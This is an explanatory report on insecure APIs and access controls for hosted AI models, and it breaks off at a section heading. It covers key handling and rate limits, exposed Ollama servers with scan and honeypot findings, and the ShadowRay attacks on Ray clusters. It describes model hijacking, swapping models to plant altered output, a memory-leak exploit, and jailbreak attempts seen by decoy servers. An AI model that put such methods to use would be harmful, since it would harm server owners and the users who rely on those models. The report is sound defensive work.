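# Insecure model APIs and access controls for hosted AI services

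## How a hosted AI model is reached, and what should control access to it

A hosted AI model runs on a server, and people use it through programs that send requests to that server over a network. The set of requests a program may send is the service's application programming interface, or API. An API has endpoints, which are network addresses that each accept one kind of request. For example, one endpoint might take a chat message and return a reply, while another might return a list of the available models. Behind the endpoints, software called an inference server loads the model and computes its output.

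Any computer on the internet can send a request to a public address, so the operator has to decide which requests to answer. The checks used to do this are called access control. Nearly all of them are older than language models, and banks, shops and mapping services have used them on their APIs for years. They still often fail in model services because logins are missing or broken, permissions are too broad, limits don't effectively restrict use, or keys end up with the wrong people.

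### The path of one request

Suppose a shop's website has a chat assistant that runs on a model rented from a provider. When a visitor types a question, the browser sends it to the shop's server, which then sends a request to the provider. The browser does not contact the provider directly because every request must include a secret, and anyone can read a web page's code. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to load the secret on a server and keep it out of browsers and apps.

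The shop's server opens an encrypted connection to the provider's chat endpoint. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), calls for encrypting all API traffic, even when the data is public. Encryption prevents eavesdropping and lets the receiver detect whether anyone altered the message on the way. It does not identify the customer, so the shop's server also puts a credential in the request's header, the block of labelled lines before the content. The credential is usually an API key, a secret string that the provider issued to the shop. The content includes the name of a model and the conversation so far.

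The provider first authenticates the request, which means checking who is making it. The server looks up the key to find the account it belongs to, and should reject the request if the key is missing or wrong. Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication*, a manual for one widely used inference server, gives the standard refusals as error code 401 for a missing key and 403 for an invalid one. The lookup identifies an account, not a person, so the provider learns that someone is using the shop's key but not who typed the question.

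The next check, authorisation, determines what that caller may do or see. For example, it determines whether an account may use a particular model, and whether a key may change the account's settings or only send chat messages. OpenAI issues standard keys for application requests and separate admin keys for managing users, projects and other keys. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides permissions more finely in one of its products. According to its *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide*, the account owner who creates an admin key can let it read spending limits, change them, or both. Someone who steals a key that can only read the limits therefore cannot raise them.

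Authorisation also covers data. If a request refers to a stored file or an earlier conversation, the server must check that the caller is allowed to access that particular item. Chandramouli and Butcher describe three ways this can go wrong. The check may be missing. It may test the wrong user, permission or item. Or the check may be correct, but the server returns an item containing privileged details that the caller should not see.

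The server then checks how much the caller has already used. A rate limit caps the number of requests or text tokens per caller in a given time. A text token is the unit of text, often a fragment of a word, in which providers measure and bill model use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate per-minute limits on requests, incoming text tokens and outgoing text tokens for each class of model. At the lowest of its three standard levels, a customer of Claude Opus 5.5 may send up to 4,000 requests and 2 million text tokens a minute and receive up to 400,000 text tokens.

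The counting method is called a token bucket (the "tokens" here are permits, not units of text). Each caller has an allowance that refills at a steady rate *r* up to a maximum *C*. Each request uses some of the allowance, and the server refuses a request when too little is left. A caller can therefore use at most *C* + *rT* over a period of length *T*, however the requests are timed. A refused caller gets error code 429, usually with the number of seconds to wait. Anthropic also applies a "ramp limit", which holds an organisation's use of a model to one step above its recent peak, so requests in a sudden surge can be refused even when usage is well below the ordinary limit.

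A spend cap stops service when a caller's spending reaches a set amount, whereas an alert only warns the caller. Anthropic caps its standard customers at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month depending on their level, and customers can set a lower cap. Once an organisation reaches the cap for its level, the API rejects its requests until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation obtains a higher limit. Customers with individually negotiated terms have no monthly cap.

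Rate limits are easy to confuse with spend caps, but they are a poor substitute. Under a limit of 400,000 text tokens a minute, a caller who never exceeds the limit can still draw 576 million text tokens of output in a day. Rate limits protect the provider's capacity from minute to minute but do little to contain the customer's bill. Chandramouli and Butcher list a control titled "Rate limits are not quotas", where a quota restricts total use over a longer period.

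Limits also have exceptions that a customer can miss. Anthropic does not count text that its servers have recently processed and cached, so a customer limited to 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if four fifths of them are cached. Anthropic still charges for cached tokens, at a lower price. Customers can also divide an account into workspaces, each with its own limit, but a spend limit on the default workspace may not count or stop some kinds of use, such as experiments in Anthropic's web console. The limit for the whole organisation does cover them.

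The model runs only at this point. It generates its reply one text token at a time, and the server counts the tokens as they appear because the reply's length isn't known in advance. The provider sends the reply to the shop's server, which passes it to the visitor. Because billing depends entirely on the authentication step, the provider charges the account linked to the key, no matter who sent the request.

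### Who runs the checks

How much of this work the customer must do depends on where the model runs. When the customer uses a provider's own API, as the shop does, the provider builds and operates every check described above. The customer has to keep the key secret, choose sensible limits, revoke the key if it leaks, and control access to its own application. The provider sees only the shop's key, so if the shop lets anyone send unlimited questions through its chat page, those questions reach the provider as valid requests from the shop.

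The second arrangement is a model service inside a cloud account, such as Amazon Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where a company rents models from the same firm that rents it storage and computing. AWS's *Data protection* describes a "shared responsibility" arrangement in which AWS protects the infrastructure, while the customer protects its account credentials and configures security for the services it uses. AWS requires encrypted connections. It recommends giving each user only the permissions their job needs, but leaves this to the customer. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS handles incidents in the service itself, and customers handle those on their own side.

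A cloud account comes with a well-developed permission system that lets an administrator specify who may call which model. The drawback is that model access becomes one of hundreds of permissions, so a credential created for another purpose with generous permissions may also give access to the models.

In the third arrangement, the user runs the server. Ollama and vLLM are two popular free inference servers for models whose files anyone can download. No provider sits between the network and the model, so the operator is responsible for all access control. Ollama requires no authentication on its local API. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach that API, so a login would add little. But this restriction is the API's only protection, and it is lost if someone makes the server reachable from elsewhere.

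vLLM offers an optional API key, and the option is narrower than it looks. As vLLM's *Security* explains, the key protects only endpoints whose addresses begin in certain ways. Others on the same server stay open, including some that run the model, some that pause it and one that replaces the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developers therefore advise operators not to rely on the key alone. They recommend a reverse proxy, a second server placed in front that forwards only listed kinds of request and adds its own authentication, rate limits and logs, together with a firewall around the ports that vLLM uses internally. An operator who sets the key and considers the matter settled has protected part of the server.

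Organisations that use several providers often add a gateway, a server that holds the API key for each provider and forwards requests from the organisation's applications to the providers. Whoever runs the gateway is the providers' customer, with keys to guard, and also an operator who must authenticate and authorise the gateway's users and limit what they spend.

### Why an API key is a weak credential

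OpenAI classes API keys as "bearer credentials", meaning that the server accepts them from whoever presents them. A key shows only that the sender has it, so the provider can't use it to distinguish an employee from a thief who sends the same key.

Keys also tend to stay valid for a long time. Keys for Ollama's paid hosted service, for example, do not expire; they work until the owner revokes them. Revoking a key is quick, taking effect within a few seconds at OpenAI, but the owner first has to know that the key has leaked, and that can take far longer. A key is a short piece of text that a developer can paste into source code, a configuration file or a message to a colleague. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may first learn of the theft from the bill.

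Bedrock offers both short-term and long-term keys. According to AWS's *API keys*, a short-term key lasts at most 12 hours and is recommended for live systems, while a long-term key lasts until a date the customer sets and is only for exploration. In *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, the security company Wiz found it surprising that AWS had introduced long-term keys, since it had spent years building short-term alternatives, which an attacker is less likely to find while they still work.

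Short-lived keys still carry risk. A short-term Bedrock key is a bearer credential, and AWS gives it the permissions of whoever generated it, so a key generated by an administrator may have very broad permissions. Developers still use long-lived keys mainly because they are convenient. Adding one to a program takes a single line of code in any programming language, with no other system to set up.

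### What is different about a model service

Each call costs money because it occupies expensive processors for seconds or minutes. Chandramouli and Butcher report that organisations adopting AI commonly overuse costly AI APIs by accident and face large unplanned bills. A malicious caller can run up such bills deliberately and with little effort, since a short request can trigger a great deal of computation. In vLLM, one setting in a request determines how many separate answers the model generates. The server's default maximum is 16,384, and the developers suggest something like 64 or 128 for servers open to the public. Limiting only the number of requests does little to control costs when a single request can produce thousands of answers.

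A thief who has no use for a strong general model can also sell the stolen access, because buyers can use it to produce code, translations, images or conversation on any subject they choose. Few people would buy a stolen key to a weather service, which provides only weather reports.

Prompts contain contracts, medical questions, unpublished code and customer records, and many services store them. Access control has to protect this text from outsiders and other customers, and may also have to keep it from the company that made the model. In Bedrock, AWS runs its own copy of each model in accounts that the model's maker cannot access, so the maker sees neither prompts nor replies.

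Many model servers accept the same request format. vLLM accepts the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own services, and Ollama offers the same API on a user's machine and on its hosted service, with only the address changed. This lets developers switch suppliers in minutes, but it also helps thieves, who can search for exposed servers with a single method and need no new software to use one once they know its address.

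None of these properties is new on its own. Companies already pay for each text message and phone call that their APIs trigger, and email services hold plenty of private data. It is unusual for one service to have all of these properties, and such a service is often set up by a small team in an afternoon.

### The OWASP list of API risks

Security engineers commonly describe these failures using a list of the ten main API risks from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. According to *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, OWASP concluded in 2019 that APIs had become widespread enough to need a list separate from its older one for web applications. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* dates the first major revision to 5 June 2023. Five of the ten categories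 matter most for model services.

Broken object-level authorisation is first on the list. An "object" is any stored item with an identifier, such as a file or an invoice, and the flaw is that the server does not check whether the caller may access it. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes the usual attack, in which the caller replaces the identifier of their own item with somebody else's and the server returns that item. Sequential identifiers make this worse because an attacker can try them all. In a chat service, one tenant (a customer among several who share the service) might log in normally, change the number of a conversation, and read another tenant's prompts because the server checked only the login and not permission to read that conversation.

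Broken authentication means that the login check is missing or that the software carries it out incorrectly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in vLLM that let callers use the API without the key the operator had set. The fault affected every version from 0.3.0 until the repair in 0.22.0, and its severity score was 9.1 out of 10. It was partly caused by the web software that vLLM is built on, so an operator could have switched the key on exactly as instructed and still have been exposed.

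Unrestricted resource consumption covers missing or badly set limits. *Unrestricted Resource Consumption* includes spending limits at outside suppliers that charge per request. For example, if a free chat page forwards every visitor's question to a paid model with no spending cap, one visitor with a simple script can run up the owner's bill overnight.

Security misconfiguration is a fault in a system's settings, and it can occur even when the code is sound. *OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* describes it as missing or insecure configuration in the infrastructure around an API. An operator makes this mistake by giving a public address to an inference server that has no login and was meant for use on one machine.

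Improper inventory management means an organisation does not know which APIs it is running. Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish "shadow" APIs, which a team sets up for testing without the usual review, from "zombie" APIs, which stayed online after being replaced. A researcher who starts a model server for a week's experiment and forgets to shut it down leaves behind an API that nobody updates or monitors. Such a server can fall under several categories at once, because it may have no login, no limits and no owner who remembers it. An engineer who fixes only one of these faults leaves the others in place.

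## Ollama: model servers open to anyone on the internet

Ollama's local API has no login, so its only protection is that other machines cannot reach it, and changing one setting removes that protection. People scanning the internet keep finding thousands of Ollama servers that answer anyone who connects, and strangers have left traces on many of them.

### How a local program becomes public

A program that accepts network connections listens on one or more of its computer's addresses. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. Its documentation explains how to change the address with a setting called OLLAMA_HOST, and gives the example value 0.0.0.0, which stands for all of the computer's IPv4 addresses, including any public one. Someone who runs Ollama on a rented server might set this value so they can use it from a laptop. Once they restart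 Ollama, anyone else on the internet can use it too, unless a firewall blocks them.

An ordinary Ollama installation does not expose its API publicly by default, as both Ollama's documentation and *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, make clear. Some reports get this wrong, including *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), which says that it does.

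The container version comes much closer to that description. A container packages a program with everything it needs and gives it a private network. Inside the container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a program listening only on that address could not receive requests even from the computer it runs on. According to *Ollama in Docker Compose with GPU and Persistent Model Storage*, the official image therefore sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0. The user must still "publish" the port, the numbered channel on which Ollama accepts connections, before requests from outside the container can get in. The sample command in Ollama's container instructions does this. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), a German guide to the problem, says that Docker, the software that runs the container, makes a published port reachable from other machines by default. Blocking the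 port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help, because Docker routes the traffic around it. Someone who copies the official command onto a rented server can therefore end up with a public model server without changing any settings.

Ollama's documentation also shows how to put the program behind a web server or a tunnelling service, which gives a local program a public web address. KIberblick notes that these examples only forward requests, so the user has to add a login. Other products can also undo the safe default. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how NemoClaw, a product from the chipmaker NVIDIA, exposed Ollama's API when Ollama ran on Windows. An attacker could then have reached the API through the owner's browser using DNS rebinding. In this attack, the owner opens a malicious page, the attacker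 points that page's web address at the owner's machine, and the browser treats requests to the machine as requests to the page's own site. The attacker could have used this access to plant lasting instructions in the model.

Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can do everything its owner can do through the API. Besides returning text, the API lists the installed models, downloads new ones, creates altered versions and deletes them. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a test on a private server that deleted a model without giving any credential. Ollama does not check who is calling, so it cannot distinguish an ordinary user from an administrator.

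Users have asked Ollama to add a login since October 2023. A contributor submitted working code for one in 2024, but Ollama's founder declined it and recommended putting a proxy in front of the program instead, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* by LeakIX, a service that searches the internet for exposed systems. People disagree about whether a missing login counts as a flaw. Software can limit access without a full login, though. For example, Redis, a database that once had the same problem, has since 2016 refused outside connections unless the operator deliberately allows them.

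### What 320,102 exposed services answered

Hou and colleagues began by searching FOFA, which indexes machines connected to the internet, on 20 April 2025. They looked for 15 programs that people use to run language models or build on them, and recognised each by clues such as its usual port or web page title. They found 320,102 services. Ollama accounted for 155,423, almost half. Open WebUI, a chat page that people often use with Ollama, accounted for 37,242, and vLLM for 6,077.

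An entry in FOFA's index shows only that a server looked like Ollama when FOFA last scanned it. The researchers therefore sent requests without credentials to the servers in a sample of 384 Ollama entries, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. Of these servers, 309 (80%) answered at least one request, 75% returned their list of installed models, 57% answered requests to generate text, and 28% responded at the endpoint for deleting a model.

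The 28% figure for deletion counts servers that returned an answer, which could be as little as a message that no such model exists. Hou and colleagues write that they sent only read-only requests, so they deleted nothing. Only 2.3% of the servers returned their version number, which the researchers attribute to hardening by operators. That is hard to believe, since an operator who hid the version number would hardly leave deletion open. The form of the requests seems a more likely cause of the gap between the two figures. If so, 28% is probably too low, because anyone who can list the models on a server with no login can normally delete them too.

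Two other programs responded far less often than Ollama in the same test, with responses from 10 of 362 vLLM services (2.8%) and 2 of 381 Open WebUI services (0.5%). Hou and colleagues suggest that such services either expose only a web page or protect the API behind it. The low rate for vLLM does not show that it is safer by default, because its API key is also optional. People who run vLLM may more often put another server in front of it, or the search may have picked up pages that merely had "vLLM" in the title. Llamafile, which packs a model and the software to run it into a single file, had the same response rate as Ollama, but the researchers found only 39 copies in the index.

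A response proves that the server was reachable and processed a stranger's request at that moment. It doesn't prove that the owner was unaware that it was open, that a thief had ever used it, or that a real model was behind the address. A missing response is just as ambiguous, because the server may require a login or the owner may have switched it off since the index last recorded it.

Entries also do not all represent separate machines. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 entries under a single domain that used only two internet addresses. The total of 320,102 therefore counts listings, and the number of computers must be smaller. More than 40% of the services accepted unencrypted connections, so anyone along the network path to those services could also read legitimate users' prompts.

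### Why the counts disagree

The table below lists counts of open Ollama servers ranging from under 8,000 to about 300,000. The highest comes from *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory about a flaw in Ollama by the security company Cyera. The lowest comes from a scan by Rapid7, another security company, as summarised by KIberblick. *Ollama Drama* (2025), by Censys, which scans the whole internet commercially, gives figures for a single day. Censys also worked with SentinelLABS on a count over a much longer period.

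| Source | Date or period | Kind of count | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Entries in a search index | 155,423 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | All hosts found | 21,100 |
| Censys | Same day | Without suspected decoys | About 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every different host seen | 175,108 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Results of a Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
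| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimate | About 300,000 |
| LeakIX | 2026 | Servers without a login | 12,269 |
| Rapid7, in KIberblick | 10 November 2026 | Open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

The largest differences between the counts arise because they cover different lengths of time. Censys found 21,100 hosts in one day, while SentinelLABS and Censys counted 175,108 over 293 days, 36% of which appeared only once. If *N* servers are open on an average day and each stays at the same address for *D* days, a scanner will find about *N*(1 + *T*/*D*) different addresses over *T* days. With *N* at 21,100, the total reaches 175,108 when *D* is about 40 days, so both figures can be right. Actual turnover is much less even, since a core of about 23,000 hosts produced roughly three quarters of all sightings while most of the others came and went.

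Counts taken over a long period can also include the same computer more than once, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. Of the SentinelLABS hosts, 56% were on the networks of fixed-line telecom companies, which include home internet providers. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a separate study by Xu and colleagues that found a similar total over a similar period, with 152,137 Ollama endpoints recorded in 362 days.

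Counts from search engines such as FOFA and Shodan also depend on how well the engine recognises each program from its stored banner, the text a server returns when a scanner connects. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares its result of over 25,000 with the 1,139 that Cisco Talos, a security research group, got from the same Shodan search in September 2025. It acknowledges that Shodan's indexing had improved but attributes the increase mainly to growth. But Censys found 21,100 servers in the same month as the Talos search, so Shodan must have been missing nearly all of them. By September 2026 Elzer and colleagues were reporting just under 20,000 on Shodan, fewer than in April.

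Honeypots, fake servers that security researchers run to record what attackers do, also inflate the numbers because a scanner can easily mistake them for real servers. Censys became suspicious because more than half of the Ollama hosts it found were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of those appeared to run 49 or more services. At Hetzner, a large German hosting company, no host ran more than 26. Removing every host with over 45 services cut the total by half. This filter can't catch a honeypot that imitates only Ollama, so some probably remain in the 10,600.

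Censys then sent two harmless questions to the remaining servers, and only about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one, compared with the 57% that Hou and colleagues report for text generation. The two teams may have counted different things as an answer, and a small computer can take longer to load a model than a scan's time limit allows. A scan of only Ollama's usual port would also have missed more than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found.

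The best evidence of how many servers a stranger could reach today comes from the LeakIX count, the Rapid7 count and the Censys count that excludes suspected decoys. They range from 7,675 to 12,269, which is fairly close for three separate scanners. Cyera's figure of 300,000 is implausible as a one-day count because it exceeds even the totals accumulated over most of a year. These figures don't show whether the problem is growing, because each scanner used a different method.

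Ollama is only part of the exposure. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, 2% of which had a login at the web-server level.

### What strangers do with an open server

Some of the open servers are in regular use. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* queried 254 of them in nine EU countries and found that between 8% and 12% had a model loaded in memory, both day and night. Ollama unloads a model after five idle minutes by default, so somebody had probably just sent a prompt to most of those with a loaded model. The queries couldn't show whether that was the owner.

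Rapid7 checked the servers' model lists for signs of use by strangers. When anyone downloads a model to an Ollama server or creates one there, its name stays on the list until someone deletes it. According to KIberblick, Rapid7 found names that pointed to strangers on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, the list held what looked like a marker, a name with no use except to show that the server had accepted a command. Some markers included the server's own address. On 1,817 servers a model had come from a bare IP address, and on 1,721 from a temporary tunnel or a throwaway download site. One server can appear in several of these groups. The operator of the download site sees the server's connection and learns that it accepts commands from strangers and can reach the outside world.

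This evidence is indirect, and Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* describes it as an interpretation of model names. An owner might have created an odd name while testing. A stranger who only sends prompts adds nothing to the model list, and one who does add an entry can delete it afterwards. The 54.8% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of servers that outsiders had changed, but it can't measure how many people were using the models for free.

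Free use can also cost the owner money directly. Rapid7 found at least one "cloud" model on 79% of the servers. The local server forwards requests for these models to Ollama's own paid service, which runs them. If the owner has signed in to that service, a stranger can spend from the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in. Strangers may also have added some of these models, since Elzer and colleagues recorded 282 attempts to add cloud models to their decoy servers.

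*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 honeypots, or decoys, that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October to imitate Ollama, vLLM and the gateway software LiteLLM. The first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were only for lists of models, version numbers or signs that the server was running. Requests from about 6% of the addresses were for a model to produce output.

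Even these mostly sent tests. A common one was a riddle about a farmer's sheep in which the numbers changed each time, to expose decoys that gave a stock reply. One client sent the same multiplication 6,408 times. Prompts meant to bypass the model's safety rules came from only about 33 addresses. The pattern looks like automated sorting, in which programs check whether a model is real and identify it before anyone relies on it.

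Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys that imitated only Ollama for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Here too, 79% asked for information about the server or its models. But 1,013 addresses, or 36%, used the main endpoint for generating text, six times Lenhard's share. Part of the difference is probably that visitors to these decoys had connected to Ollama's usual port, while Lenhard's decoys also attracted many callers looking for unrelated software. Most prompts were again trivial, and about 60% of those sent to the main endpoint were simple arithmetic.

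Neither study shows how much real work strangers do on open servers. Elzer and colleagues' decoys ran no model and could return only stock replies and basic sums, so a visitor who wanted working output would have tested them and left. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), however, describes three operators who used the company's decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers to power their own tools between March and May 2026. Two of these tools searched for security holes without human guidance. The security company Sysdig reported a similar case in June, in which someone connected an attack tool to an open Ollama server. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, the use of someone else's model access without permission. Sysdig says self-hosted servers are appealing targets because they have no quota and generate no invoice. Thieves also resell access to hijacked servers.

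Some visitors tried to change the server. Elzer and colleagues logged 27 requests that would have made a model show its users pleas for bitcoin, 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an official one, and attempts to install cryptocurrency miners. Lenhard considers an attempt to swap the model the most novel attack on the Vectoral decoys. After a successful swap, an application that depends on the server would keep requesting the model by the same name but receive the output of the attacker's version.

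This matters most where the application acts on what the model writes. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of its hosts had models able to call tools, meaning they can request actions such as running code or opening a file. It considers this the most serious risk. The figure doesn't show whether any tools were connected to those models. Ollama passes the model's request back to the program that sent the prompt, and that program runs the tool, so a stranger who calls an open server would normally run tools only on their own machine. The owner is at risk when a stranger replaces the model and the owner's application carries out the new model's requests.

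### A memory leak that anyone could reach

On 5 May 2026 Cyera published details of CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in the Ollama code that loads model files. Its severity score was 9.1 out of 10. A model file consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and it records where each table begins and how big it is. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) explains that an attacker could send a file whose recorded positions and sizes ran past its real end. Ollama would then read past the file's data into whatever else the program had in memory.

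According to Cyera, that memory can contain other users' prompts, system prompts (the standing instructions an application gives its model) and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often keep API keys and passwords in them. The attack, which took three API calls, can therefore expose keys to expensive services elsewhere, even when the server runs only a small free model.

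Mistakes of this kind are common in software that reads complicated files, and the damage depends largely on who can send the file. If Ollama had required a key, only a company's own staff or someone with a stolen credential could have exploited the flaw. On a server that accepts connections only from its own machine, an attacker would have needed a program already running there or a trick like the one in the NemoClaw case. On an open server, anyone could exploit the flaw, because the endpoints the owner uses to add a model also accept files from strangers.

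LeakIX argues that without a login, anyone on the internet can exploit any flaw later found in Ollama. It concedes that a login would not prevent the flaws themselves. Logins can also fail, as vLLM's faulty key check did, but an attacker would then need a flaw in the login as well as one in Ollama, and an operator could stop the attack by fixing either one.

*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fix to 25 February, in version 0.17.1, more than two months before Cyera's advisory made the problem public. Ollama downloads its own updates on macOS and Windows, but on Linux, which most rented servers run, the user has to run the installer again. Someone who set up a server for a weekend experiment is unlikely to do so.

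Fixes can take a long time to reach all servers. An older flaw, CVE-2024-37032, let an attacker take control of a server by making it download a model from a malicious site. The site supplied a file path where Ollama expected an identifier, and Ollama wrote the attacker's file to that path. Version 0.1.34 fixed the flaw, but in 2026 LeakIX found about 1,000 servers still running vulnerable versions, roughly one in twelve of those it counted. People appear to be still trying similar methods. On 55 servers, Rapid7 found model names containing encoded paths to files such as password lists and cloud settings, although these names don't show that the attempts succeeded.

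An owner can close an open server in minutes by setting it to listen only on the local address again or, for a container, by publishing the port only to the local machine. For remote access, KIberblick recommends a private network or a proxy with a login. It also suggests limiting the server's outgoing connections so that a stranger can't make it download a model from an unknown site. These measures do not undo an earlier compromise. Rapid7 advises owners to treat a server with an unexplained model as compromised. KIberblick says deleting the model is not enough and tells owners to replace every credential the server could read and rebuild the machine.

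## Ray: a missing login that its makers called a design choice

Ray is free software that spreads AI work over many computers, and until November 2025 it had no login of its own. A stranger who finds an open Ray cluster can run any program on every machine in it, while an open Ollama server lets them use and alter its models. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, defended the missing login as a deliberate choice. Security researchers replied that users would put Ray on the internet regardless of the instructions in the manual, and attackers soon found clusters that users had exposed.

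### Why submitting a job means running any program

Training a large model, or serving one to many users, often takes more memory and computing power than one machine has. Ray joins machines into a cluster, with a head node that coordinates the work and worker nodes that do most of it. A developer marks the parts of a Python program that can run separately, and Ray sends them to machines with free processors and collects the results.

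The developer starts the work by sending a job to the head node through Ray's Jobs API. The job contains a command, and Ray runs it. Ray's security documentation warns that Ray does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, malware that hides deep in a system. A filter would also struggle to tell them apart, because legitimate training programs also read files, open network connections and use every processor they can get. It would be more useful to check who sent the job, which Ray did not do.

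Ray also does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other or give developers different permissions, so anyone who can submit a job can interfere with everyone else's. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, the security company Bishop Fox warned that an attacker could also use Ray on a cloud service to obtain highly privileged credentials for the cloud account.

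### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 Bishop Fox, the security company Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed that the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was a flaw. This was the missing login on the Jobs API, which had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Ray's security boundary is the network around the cluster, and the operator has to keep untrusted machines outside it. One of the flaws that Anyscale did fix let a malformed web address make Ray's dashboard, its control page, run code. But anyone able to send that address could also have asked Ray to run the same code in the normal way, so the flaw gave an attacker no new power. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect the network. It accepted that "reasonable minds can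 differ" and promised to add a login in a later release as a second layer of defence.

The researchers based their case on how people installed Ray. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, describes ready-made installation templates that made the dashboard accept connections on all of a machine's addresses. The Jobs API uses the same port as the dashboard, so anyone who opened the dashboard to colleagues or the public also let them run code. Industry experts consulted by Oligo did not know that the dashboard included a Jobs API. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue more generally that exposed servers are a predictable result when software assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to supply it, and that carelessness alone does not explain them.

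The dispute also made the problem harder to notice. A "disputed" label means that the programme that issues CVE identifiers takes no side, but Oligo Security found that many scanning tools skipped entries with that label. Google's OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, did not list this one at the time. OSV now lists it in *CVE-2023-48022* and still marks it as disputed.

Even a scanner that includes the flaw may get the affected versions wrong. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) reproduces a GitHub advisory that GitHub staff did not review until September 2025, and it lists 2.49.2 as the last affected version. Ray 2.51.1 also had no login, but a tool that relied on this range would treat it as safe.

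### What attackers did with open clusters

Oligo Security named both the flaw and the attacks on it ShadowRay. Its researchers found hundreds of compromised clusters, many already running software that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers. The clusters belonged to medical companies, universities and video-analytics firms, among others.

The researchers also found database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and credentials for OpenAI, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. For most of these, the evidence shows only that an attacker could have taken them. But the job histories recorded commands that had successfully read password hashes, the scrambled forms in which a computer stores its users' passwords.

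Oligo Security says the attacks had been going on for at least seven months, but the earliest miner it found dated from 21 February 2024, about a month before the report. The seven-month figure is based on internet records showing that an address linked to this miner had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023. An open port doesn't prove that an attack was under way. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, also gives September 2023 as the start, but it takes that date from Oligo Security.

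The company's estimate that the affected machines and computing power were worth almost a billion dollars also calls for caution. The company cites a top price of $858,480 to rent one machine from Amazon for a year. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year, and most machines cost far less. The estimate is the value of the equipment the attackers could reach, not the victims' losses or the attackers' earnings.

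A second wave came to light in November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), also writing for Oligo Security, attribute it to different attackers, who had turned compromised clusters into a self-spreading network. The attackers first sent out jobs that made vulnerable clusters contact an address they controlled, which showed them which clusters they could exploit. They then used Ray's own scheduling to run their program on every machine in a cluster, and used captured clusters to look for more. Their scripts, which a language model appears to have written, used only about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention, and they also shut down rival groups' miners.

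One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another victim's server, the researchers found a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access. They report that the attackers copied database credentials and used some clusters to flood other websites with traffic.

Lumelsky and Elbaz think this operation may have begun in September 2024, but the activity they date precisely is from November 2025. GitLab removed the attackers' scripts from its site on 5 November, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. GitHub closed their account a week later, and they opened another within two hours. These removals give some outside support to a report that otherwise relies on one company, which sells protection against such attacks.

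The report's count of more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers is much weaker evidence of harm than the hundreds of clusters in the first report, where researchers had seen signs of intrusion. The larger count comes from the search engine Shodan, includes honeypots, and covers servers that nobody had shown to be compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare it with "a few thousand" in 2024 but elsewhere call the growth tenfold, which would mean a starting figure of over 20,000.

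### A login arrives, switched off

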